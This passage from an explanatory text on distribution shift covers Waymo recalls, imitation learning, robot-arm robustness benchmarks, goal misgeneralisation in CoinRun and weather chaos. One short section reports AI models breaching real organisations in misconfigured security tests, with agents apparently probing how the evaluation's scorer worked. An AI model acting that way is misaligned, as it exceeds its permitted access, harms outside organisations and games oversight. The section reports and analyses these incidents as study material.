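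An increase from 5 to 9 requests a minute adds only 48 seconds to the wait, but at 12 a minute the queue keeps growing. After an hour, 120 requests are open and the latest car will wait 12 minutes. If the rate then drops to 9 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only one request a minute and takes two hours to clear. When staff are close to capacity, a small increase in requests can therefore cause much longer waits.

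The power cut caused a covariate shift, because dark traffic signals became far more common while the right way to cross a junction with one stayed the same. The cars had mostly learned how to do this. The problem was that so many cars needed help at once, which a test with one car at one dark junction could not have revealed. Smaller power cuts had not revealed it either, since Waymo reports that the procedure worked well in those.

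Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Under the same policy, ten times as many cars send ten times as many requests. The company plans to reduce λ by giving cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This shortens the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings.

Experts quoted by Axios suspected another cause. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, so some cars may have lost contact with the remote staff altogether. Waymo does not mention this in its account, but the two explanations could both be true. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said "This is not an edge case," because California loses power all the time. She has a point, since a power cut puts out many traffic lights at once. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, suggested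 that Waymo hold mock disaster drills, which would at least test the whole fleet and its support staff under load at the same time.

### School buses and an old rule

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and drivers must wait until the bus turns off the lights and folds the sign back. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began slowing or stopping for school buses and then driving past them while the arm was still out. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

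Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle. The older features then made the car drive on to get out of the way.

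This could happen if the new method predicted that a stopped bus was about to pull out. In ordinary traffic, that prediction is useful, and making room for the bus is polite. But if the bus is still loading children, a car that responds the same way will drive past the open door.

School buses, their lights and the children were as common as before and looked the same. But the planner takes its input from the prediction component, so when engineers replaced that component, the distribution of the planner's inputs shifted. In a 2015 paper on maintaining machine-learning systems, Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up this problem as "changing anything changes everything". They were writing mainly about models that mix many inputs, where a change in one input can alter the best weight for all the others. In Waymo's case, a change to the predictions altered the effect of a rule that had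 not changed.

Testing each component separately would probably not have caught this fault, because it came from combining the new predictions with the rule, and only in one situation. The new predictions may have been better on average, and the rule had worked for a long time. A system with 20 components has 190 pairs that might interact, and each pair would need testing in every kind of traffic.

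Waymo had designed the software so that clearing the way for a school bus could take priority over staying stopped beside one. Its remedy reversed this order. This fix is more robust than restoring the old predictions, because a car that must wait for an extended stop arm will wait whatever the prediction component outputs, at least if it perceives the arm correctly.

The first known case occurred on 22 September, and in October engineers investigated why such cases had become more frequent. NHTSA opened its own evaluation that month in response to one incident. It reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened earlier, because the fleet drove about two million miles a week. Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November but did not decide to call this a recall until December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Updating every car this way is much faster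 than a mechanical recall, although the fault had also spread through the fleet in a software update.

### School buses after the fix

The violations continued after the December recall, and Austin's school district had documented 23 in total by late January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). On 23 January, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an inquiry. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but cannot order them.

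The NTSB's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe an event in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other passenger vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

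The weather was clear, the road dry and the light good, so there is no obvious distribution shift. This also looks like a different fault from the one in the recall report, which was a conflict between two rules. Here the car was uncertain about the bus, and a remote agent's wrong answer replaced its correct first response. The answer came quickly, whereas remote confirmation had been too slow during the power cut. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent gave that answer.

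On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 software update had been adequate. Its review covers 2,895 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour considerably and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true, because an update can remove the cause that engineers identified and leave others that produce the same visible behaviour. The January event suggests that this partly explains the later violations.

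### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) reports that the flood then swept the car into a creek. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022.

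The car recognised the deep water, even though deep water is rare on fast roads. Its software was set to slow down instead of stopping, which was not a strong enough response. Waymo has not explained why it was set this way. One plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, and most water on roads is shallow.

If p is the probability that the water is impassable, D the cost of driving into impassable water and S the cost of stopping for no reason, a car should stop when

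p × D > (1 − p) × S

With invented values of D = 200 and S = 1, the car should stop whenever p is above about 0.5%. Suppose one patch of water in 1,000 is impassable in ordinary rain, and one in 20 during a flash flood. The car should then cross a patch in ordinary rain but stop at one in a flash flood, even if the two look the same to its cameras. This is label shift, as in the medical screening example. A rule that suits ordinary rain can therefore be wrong in a flood even when the car makes no error in perception, unless the software also takes the weather into account.

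### The operational design domain

Waymo's first response, on the day of the accident, was to change its maps and weather rules so that its cars would not drive when and where flooding was more likely on faster roads. This narrowed the operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which an automated vehicle is approved to drive.

The car's automation is possible partly because it is limited to the domain. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4 on a scale by the engineering body SAE International. According to the NTSB, a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving without human intervention, but only in specific areas or conditions, and it must be able to come to a safe stop by itself if something fails. Hodge and colleagues write that safety is no longer guaranteed outside the domain.

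Software can still fail inside its domain, because the domain is a description that people write and the training data may cover it badly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a program that reads traffic signs for a car meant for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the program's domain, while a European sign that appears in only a handful of training pictures is inside the domain but still out-of-distribution for the model. The model may also have failed to learn some signs that were common enough in the data, because of how developers trained it. Flooded fast roads were inside Waymo's domain until 20 April, and the accident showed that the software was not ready for them.

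Engineers normally try to lower the expected loss by improving the model. Narrowing the domain lowers it without changing the model, by bringing P(x, y) close to zero for situations the model handles badly. This needs no new training data or finished diagnosis, so it can happen within hours. The restrictions were already in place when Waymo's safety board decided on the recall, four days after the accident. The final remedy took longer, and NHTSA replied to the recall report by asking Waymo for an amended report describing a final remedy.

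The method means fewer rides, and it works only if the company can predict where the bad conditions will be. Rain is forecast and low-lying roads are mapped, but floods still occur in unexpected streets, and power cuts come with even less warning. In May 2026, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restrictions had been aimed at faster roads.

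School buses, by contrast, run on a timetable. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children travelled to and from school, and Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. The car in the January incident passed the bus at 7:55 a.m., so Waymo was evidently still operating at those hours then and relying on its software fix.

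### Roadworks on the freeway

Before these problems began, Waymo had expanded its service to California's freeways, where it started carrying passengers in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. At freeway roadworks, vehicles travel at high speeds, the layout of cones and signs can change overnight, and people work on foot next to the traffic.

The table lists the events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, and later events that Rivers reports from a second recall.

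| Date in 2026 | What happened | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | In Phoenix, a car drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | 1 |
| 19 April | The same, again in Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | 8 |
| 9 November | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | 3 |

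Waymo gives two causes for the spring events and joins them with "and/or", so it is unclear how many events each one explains. In some cases, the software failed to recognise the roadworks. Of the failures in these four episodes, this one is closest to a standard example of an out-of-distribution input, because familiar objects such as cones and signs appeared in arrangements that the model had not learned to interpret. In other cases, the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway and too little to staying out of the closed lane. That is a design choice about priorities, like the one that led to cars passing school buses.

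Seven cars made the same kind of mistake in one area on one day. Human drivers differ in eyesight, attention and experience, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably get it right, whereas cars with identical software are likely to misread it one after another. Each of the seven events put workers at risk, but together they may provide little more information than a single event would.

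The company also says in its description that cars might "drive at speed" through the roadworks. Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that his car had sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. The later software reduces speed whenever the car detects that it may be in roadworks. Slowing down seems a good principle for unfamiliar situations in general, because it limits the damage even if the car never identifies its surroundings.

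As after the flood, Waymo restricted driving first and updated its software later. It restricted freeway driving in April, relaxed the restriction after improving its information about closures, and imposed a new one on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area events. It began installing the new software on 16 June. When it filed the first version of the recall report with NHTSA the next day, the restrictions were still in force and it could describe the software remedy only in outline. Cars started to return to the freeways on 25 June.

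The problem came back in autumn. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed part of US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it had offered them, and on 19 November it filed a new recall for the entire fleet. There had been no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. At the end of the month, Waymo's only remedy was again to keep its cars off freeways.

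The counts don't establish whether the June software made a car less likely to enter a closure. Waymo had enlarged its service area in California in August, and nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars encountered before and after the update. The events do show that the company's own tests were a poor guide to whether the cars were ready, since it had relied on them when it put the cars back on the freeway.

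A second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November involved a much smaller change in the surroundings. A car was following a police officer's hand signals at a junction when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A human driver would normally assume that an officer who disappears behind a van is still there and that the last instruction still applies. Software needs some way to keep track of both, and its designers have to decide how long an instruction should last once the officer is out of sight. Waymo had updated the whole fleet by 6 November.

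### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its data over 170 million miles suggest that they are 13 times safer when it comes to crashes involving pedestrians (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*). All these figures come from Waymo, which has an interest in the results.

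The comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark, because Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. If it keeps them off flooded roads, its crash rate falls, so a fair comparison would also leave out human crashes on flooded roads. Waymo says its benchmarks are statistically comparable. Even a large error in them would not reverse the result. If human drivers in the same conditions crashed at half the benchmark rate, the 95% reduction would become 90% and the 82% reduction would become 64%.

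So the cars may well be much safer than human drivers on average and still behave badly near school buses and roadworks. A crash rate is an average over all the miles driven, and most of those are on ordinary streets, much as daytime photographs dominated the pedestrian classifier's score. The rate also counts only crashes, and Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault in its recall or from the closed freeway lanes, so those events did not affect it.

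Large mileage gives surprisingly little assurance about rare situations. Suppose that a certain kind of road closure occurs once in a million miles. A fleet that has driven 170 million miles has then met it about 170 times. If all 170 encounters went well, and each was independent of the others, the true failure rate p could still be as high as the value that solves

(1 − p)^170 = 0.05

which is about 1.7%, at the usual 95% confidence. Over the next 1,000 encounters, that would mean 17 failures. Since the cars share their software and may meet the same closure many times in one night, the encounters are not really independent, and the assurance is weaker still.

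It would be useful to compare the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally with the share that human drivers pass illegally on the same streets. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the company did not include those numbers in its report to NHTSA.

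## Robot arms and game-playing agents in slightly altered surroundings

A program that steers a car or moves a robot arm partly determines its own next input. When an image classifier mislabels a photograph, the mistake doesn't affect the next photograph it receives, but if a robot arm stops two centimetres short of a cup, its next camera image shows the gripper in the wrong place. If the training data contained only successful grasps, that image is out-of-distribution, and the arm is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error. The model causes this shift itself, as it does when people act on its predictions, but here the shift happens within seconds and can occur without retraining.

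### How one mistake leads to more

Many robots learn by imitation. An expert, either a person or a planning program, demonstrates a task, and engineers train a model to choose the expert's action in each situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from the model's errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step adds 1 to the loss, and the expert makes no mistakes. Let e_t be the probability that the learner chooses a wrong action at step t in a situation the expert would also reach. The average of e_t over all T steps is e, the error rate engineers measure when they test the learner on new demonstrations.

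Until its first mistake, the learner follows the expert's path, so the probability that the first mistake happens at step t is at most e_t. After that, the measured error rate no longer applies, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. There are never more than T of those, and the values of e_t add up to e × T, so

expected cost ≤ Σ e_t × T = e × T²

If the learner could recover at once from every mistake and kept the same error rate, the expected cost would be only e × T.

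With e = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 1 wrong step with recovery and up to 100 without it. To reach 100, a learner would have to get the first step wrong every time and be unable to recover. It would have an average error rate of 1% on the expert's path and still fail at every step. If the risk is instead 1% at each step, and no mistake can be undone, the expected number of wrong steps is

Σ (1 − 0.99^t), summed over t from 1 to 100 ≈ 37

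A milder case is a program that has to keep repeating the same digit, 0 or 1, and does so by copying its own last output. One mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake reverses it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for this kind of problem that gives about 29 mistakes.

The bound of e × T² is a worst case, and in many tasks mistakes do less harm. Ross and colleagues also proved that the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most u × e × T. Here e is the learner's error rate in the situations it actually reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over afterwards. A driver who drifts towards the edge of a lane can steer back within a few steps, so u is small, but on a cliff road u may be close to T.

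### DAgger

More demonstrations of the same kind don't solve this problem, because a good expert rarely gets into the situations from which the learner needs to recover. Ross and colleagues therefore collected data on the situations the learner reached. Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), begins with ordinary imitation. The learner then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation with the action the expert would have taken. Engineers add these labelled examples to the old data, retrain the learner and repeat the process.

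One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track that floats in space. With ordinary imitation, extra laps by a human expert brought no improvement because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each with about one lap of data. In a Mario game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a learner that ended up right against one had no example of how to get past it and often got stuck. DAgger's corrections included such positions, and the learner eventually got free.

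The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program used the letter it had just read as a clue to the next one. The program read 83.6% of letters correctly with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. A misread letter changed only a small part of the next input, because the rest was the picture of the next letter.

DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in situations the learner's actions led to, which is harder than demonstrating a task. The learner also has to make its mistakes during training. That is fine in a racing game, but learning to drive on a road or work next to a person requires a simulator or a human ready to take over.

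### Moving the camera, the arm and the objects

Robot arms increasingly run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. By 2025, many models completed over 90% of its tasks. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for differences in object positions too small to see.

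*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of the simulation at a time and measured how often ten models still succeeded. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
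| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

Changes to the camera viewpoint and the arm's starting pose mattered most. When the viewpoint changes, the same pixel corresponds to a different place on the table. An unusual starting pose puts the arm in the kind of position it would otherwise reach only after a mistake.

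Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but only some of them are. They turned the camera by as little as 2 degrees, but also moved it to as much as twice its original distance or swung it around the scene by up to 75 degrees. After one of the larger changes, a person controlling the arm through that camera would also need a moment to adjust.

A second camera on the arm's wrist explains some of the differences between models. With every image blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. With only the main camera blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still completed 43% to 67% of the tasks. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its close-up view of the object changes little when the main camera moves or the room gets darker.

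Newer models do better on this benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its model scored 98.2% in the original setting, 87.8% over all the changes, and 96.2% with altered starting poses. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another model fell from 96.75% to 80.03%. But the two main weaknesses are still common. Six models tested for *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 58% when the camera changed and 60% when the robot changed.

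### Do the models ignore their instructions?

Rewording an instruction did relatively little harm in the tests by Fei and colleagues, possibly because the models made little use of the instruction. When OpenVLA-OFT was given no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed in the Object group, one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When it was asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm usually still went for the original object.

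Zhou and colleagues observed similar behaviour. When they replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movements. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) attributes failures to follow instructions to visual shortcuts. If one scene almost always appears with one task in the training data, the model can predict the movements from the scene alone. The paper proposes running the model with and without the instruction and amplifying the difference between the two outputs.

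Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, object that the models do respond to language, but in the wrong way. They examined 381 runs of π0.5, the successor to π0, with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of the runs, the arm carried out a movement familiar from training, either for the original task or for another one. In only 4% did it move without a coherent plan. Changing the instruction sometimes made the arm switch to the wrong familiar task, so the words did have an effect.

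When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so it was not simply repeating a fixed path. In nine other tests, they swapped two objects and then shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm adjusted its path to the shift but reached for the object now near the target's usual place, regardless of which object the instruction named.

The two accounts are compatible because LIBERO's groups of tasks differ. In most groups, the layout of the scene identifies the task, so a model can succeed in training without using the instruction. In the Goal group, ten tasks share one scene and differ only in the instruction. Neither kind of training teaches a model to use the instruction and the scene together, for example to find the named object in an unfamiliar place. This is another case of underspecification, since a model that looks for the named object and one that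 repeats a memorised movement fit the demonstrations equally well.

Some early tests also made models look worse than they were. On LIBERO-PRO's public leaderboard, π0.5 had an average success rate of about 1% when the task changed. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that this result depends on which instruction the tester gave the model, and that repeating the test with the instruction from the altered task's own file gave 26%. That is still poor, but a test that gives a model the wrong instruction can't measure whether it would have followed the right one.

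### Randomised simulation

In randomised simulation, engineers vary the lighting, the camera, the objects' positions and other conditions during training so that the robot can't rely on any single arrangement. If the range is wide enough, it may cover the conditions in a real kitchen. Each example takes little effort to produce because a simulator can automatically generate scenes and check whether each attempt succeeded.

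Fei and colleagues continued training OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful simulated runs in varied scenes. Its success rate on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. When the camera was changed, the rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but when the starting pose was changed, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training and test scenes came from the same software and varied in the same ways, so these results show little about changes that nobody thought to include.

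Singh and Kanjilal went further and moved every object and piece of furniture in about 130,000 simulated runs. Their model also receives a list of the objects and their positions, which a separate vision component estimates from the camera image. On LIBERO-PRO, the model succeeded in 55% of the tests with swapped objects or changed tasks. The best of six earlier models scored 11% on the leaderboard, though that figure includes the disputed 1%.

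To check whether the arm used the estimated positions, the researchers shuffled the positions in the list and left the camera images unchanged. The arm's success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The model did worst in one of the tests that changed how objects looked, and the researchers had not randomised appearance. They work for the company that built the model and report only one training run, so an independent repeat would be useful.

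More varied training data can also hurt performance if the model can't perceive what has changed. Chen and colleagues created extra training scenes by mirroring the originals, so that the same instruction required a different movement. When they mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, so the model had to learn two conflicting movements for nearly the same picture. Mirroring the scenes from left to right instead, or shifting them as well as mirroring them, made the difference visible and restored performance. The full method raised success on swapped objects from 36% to 59%.

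Models that adapt better may be somewhat less reliable on easy cases. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that succeeded in 57.5% of LIBERO-PRO's tests with swapped objects, compared with 20.8% for π0.5. But its average over altered and unaltered tasks together was 64.5%. Since the changes lowered its success rate by no more than 15 points in any group of tasks, it completed at most about 80% of the unaltered ones, compared with the usual 90% or more. A factory that can keep its parts in fixed positions might reasonably prefer the less adaptable model.

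### Tests on physical robots

Failures in simulation could be a by-product of the simulator, and the few physical tests are small. Chen and colleagues trained a real industrial arm, a UR5e, with 400 demonstrations per model. With ordinary training, it succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts when the objects stood in positions absent from the demonstrations. It succeeded in 35 of 40 with the same number of demonstrations, chosen and paired so that one instruction required different movements in different layouts, and this difference is far too large to be chance.

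*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) adds 200 physical runs with missing, contradictory or delayed camera images. In one test, the researchers moved the target nearby and put another object in its old place. Overall, the real arms were sensitive to the same things as the simulated ones, including missing views and objects moved from their training positions, but the effect of delay depended on the task and the model.

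Task difficulty also matters. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a new training method let an arm handle a laptop lid in all 30 attempts from camera positions it had not been trained on. In a headphone-stand task, the arm succeeded in only 14 of 30 attempts, up from 5 with the older method. Headphones are thin and need precise alignment, and their depth is hard to judge from a new angle. A laptop lid is larger, and its hinge limits how it can move.

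### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Compounding error makes a system lose its skill in unfamiliar conditions. In goal misgeneralisation, the system stays skilled in a new setting but uses that skill to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example.

Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to obtain more of a numerical reward. Only the coin gave a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, but in the test it could be anywhere the character could reach.

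The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward, so nothing in the training could have favoured getting the coin. Going right may also be easier to learn, since it doesn't require recognising a coin.

The researchers then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher proportions helped more. At 2%, the agent had only a small incentive to seek the coin rather than just run right. In a later experiment, a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right still collected 55.5% of randomly placed coins. If the same rate applied here, an agent that always ran right would lose only about 0.9% of its possible reward (2% × 44.5%).

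Small changes like this don't always work. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of a level could find them anywhere in the level. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

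### Is "goal" the right word?

In *CoinRun*, a simple program from Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) collected 55.5% of the coins by choosing at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Nobody would say that this program had a goal. The trained agent collected 59.1%, and Armstrong and colleagues think it probably gained the extra 3.6 percentage points by avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. They also describe the agent jumping against the right-hand wall forever with the coin just behind it. Saying that the agent runs right and avoids danger describes this behaviour about as well as any statement about its goals.

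Langosco and colleagues offer a more careful definition, which compares two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. The first treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward R, and the second as a device that follows some fixed rule d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible rules

Here η is how plausible each reward or rule seemed beforehand. Under this definition, a failure is goal misgeneralisation if the system earns little reward in the new setting but p_agent is larger on average. In a small grid world, one policy went to the goal's old location, and the agent explanation made its path about eight million times more probable than the device explanation did. For another policy, which got stuck when its starting point moved, the device explanation was slightly better.

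On this view, saying that an agent has a "goal" is a compact way to predict its behaviour and implies nothing about desire or awareness. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments and that the list of possible rewards is hard to choose. They did not apply the calculation to CoinRun.

The word "goal" fits the maze experiment better than CoinRun. In new mazes, the agent reached the upper right corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Because each maze needs a different series of turns to reach that corner, "go to the corner" explains the agent's success, while a rule such as "keep moving right" would not.

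Even in CoinRun, no single goal explained everything the agent had learned. The agent had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases. Someone who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

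The distinction matters in practice because a skilled system with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck. A robot arm that freezes is a nuisance, but one that smoothly picks up the wrong bottle may finish the task with it before anyone notices.

### Security tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published in August by the evaluation organisation METR, covers a July test in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases, the exercise was meant to be closed, but the models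 could reach systems outside it.

The misconfigured evaluations count as distribution shift if the models had learned from exercises in which every system they could reach was a permitted target. This would be a concept shift, because a real organisation's server may look much like a practice one, but the right action changes from attacking it to leaving it alone. Either way, the missing barrier was an ordinary engineering fault that would have been dangerous with any model capable of such an attack.

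Distribution shift explains less of the Hugging Face attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, that aim could have led them out of bounds even if the test had closely resembled their training.

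## Weather forecasting: chaos and unprecedented storms

The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting data can ruin a forecast even when the model is perfect. A model trained on past weather can also fail because its training data contains no storm like the one it has to forecast. Researchers can study these problems separately, by restarting a simulation from almost the same state and measuring how fast the two runs diverge, or by removing storms from the training data and checking which forecasts get worse.

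### Lorenz's rounded number

By 1960, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was simulating weather with a model of 12 variables. To examine part of a run more closely, he restarted the simulation with a line of numbers from an earlier printout. About an hour later, the computer had simulated two months of weather, which no longer resembled the first run. According to the American Physical Society, Lorenz first suspected a weak vacuum tube, but he had entered 0.506 instead of 0.506127 because the printout showed only three of the six decimal places the computer stored.

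Motter and Campbell (2013), in *Chaos at fifty*, quote Lorenz's recollection that the differences doubled about every four days. At that rate, a difference of 0.000127 takes 13 doublings, or 52 days, to reach 1. This fits his memory that all resemblance disappeared in the second month.

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) showed that the problem extended beyond one program. In a deterministic system that stays within bounds and never repeats itself, slightly different starting states usually lead to considerably different outcomes. A bounded system must eventually return close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, it would then repeat its earlier path, so in a system that never repeats itself, they must grow.

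His example had only three variables. According to a history of the discovery by Lewis, Lorenz found it by running another researcher's seven-variable model of a fluid heated from below, which reduced to three variables when the heating was strong:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is how fast the fluid turns over, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a steady gradient. The equations contain no randomness, yet the fluid never settles into a cycle, and the Lyapunov exponent is positive.

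### Why a climate is easier to predict than a day

Motter and Campbell point out that Lorenz's rounded run was as representative of his model's behaviour as the original. The storms came on different days, but the same kinds of weather occurred. A climate is the distribution of weather over many years, and it depends on conditions such as sunlight and the composition of the air. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

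Global warming shifts this distribution, though chaos does not. In a stable climate, record heat and record cold should be about equally common. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the weather of 2020 with records from 1979 to 2017 at points across the globe, and counted 162,751 new heat records and 32,991 new cold records. A model trained on the earlier years therefore has to forecast weather in a climate that has since changed.

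### A limit of about two weeks

In a simple chaotic system such as the logistic map, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount of time, so there is no fixed limit to prediction. In 1969, Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict because errors grow faster at small scales and then spread to larger ones. Each improvement in precision therefore extends the forecast by less time than the one before.

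Suppose that halving today's errors extends useful forecasts by five days, and that each further halving adds two-thirds as much time as the previous one. These numbers are invented, but they show how a limit arises. Even an endless series of improvements would add only

5 + 3.3 + 2.2 + … = 5 / (1 − 2/3) = 15 days

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how tiny differences grow in the real atmosphere. They grow fastest in rising moist air and can completely change the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread outward and, after about two weeks, affect even the largest weather systems.

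Many people call any sensitivity to small differences the "butterfly effect", after a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Selz and Craig use the term only for the rapid growth of small errors that sets a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Current forecasts start with errors large enough to affect big weather systems directly, so this limit would start to dominate only if those errors shrank to about a tenth of their present size.

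### Ensemble forecasts

Forecasters can measure the effect of this sensitivity on a given day, though they can't remove it. In an ensemble forecast, they run the model many times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the observations. If 10 of 50 runs produce a storm, they can put its probability at about 20%. The faster the runs spread apart, the less predictable the weather is.

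To score such a forecast, researchers often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average distance of the runs from what happened − ½ × average distance between two runs

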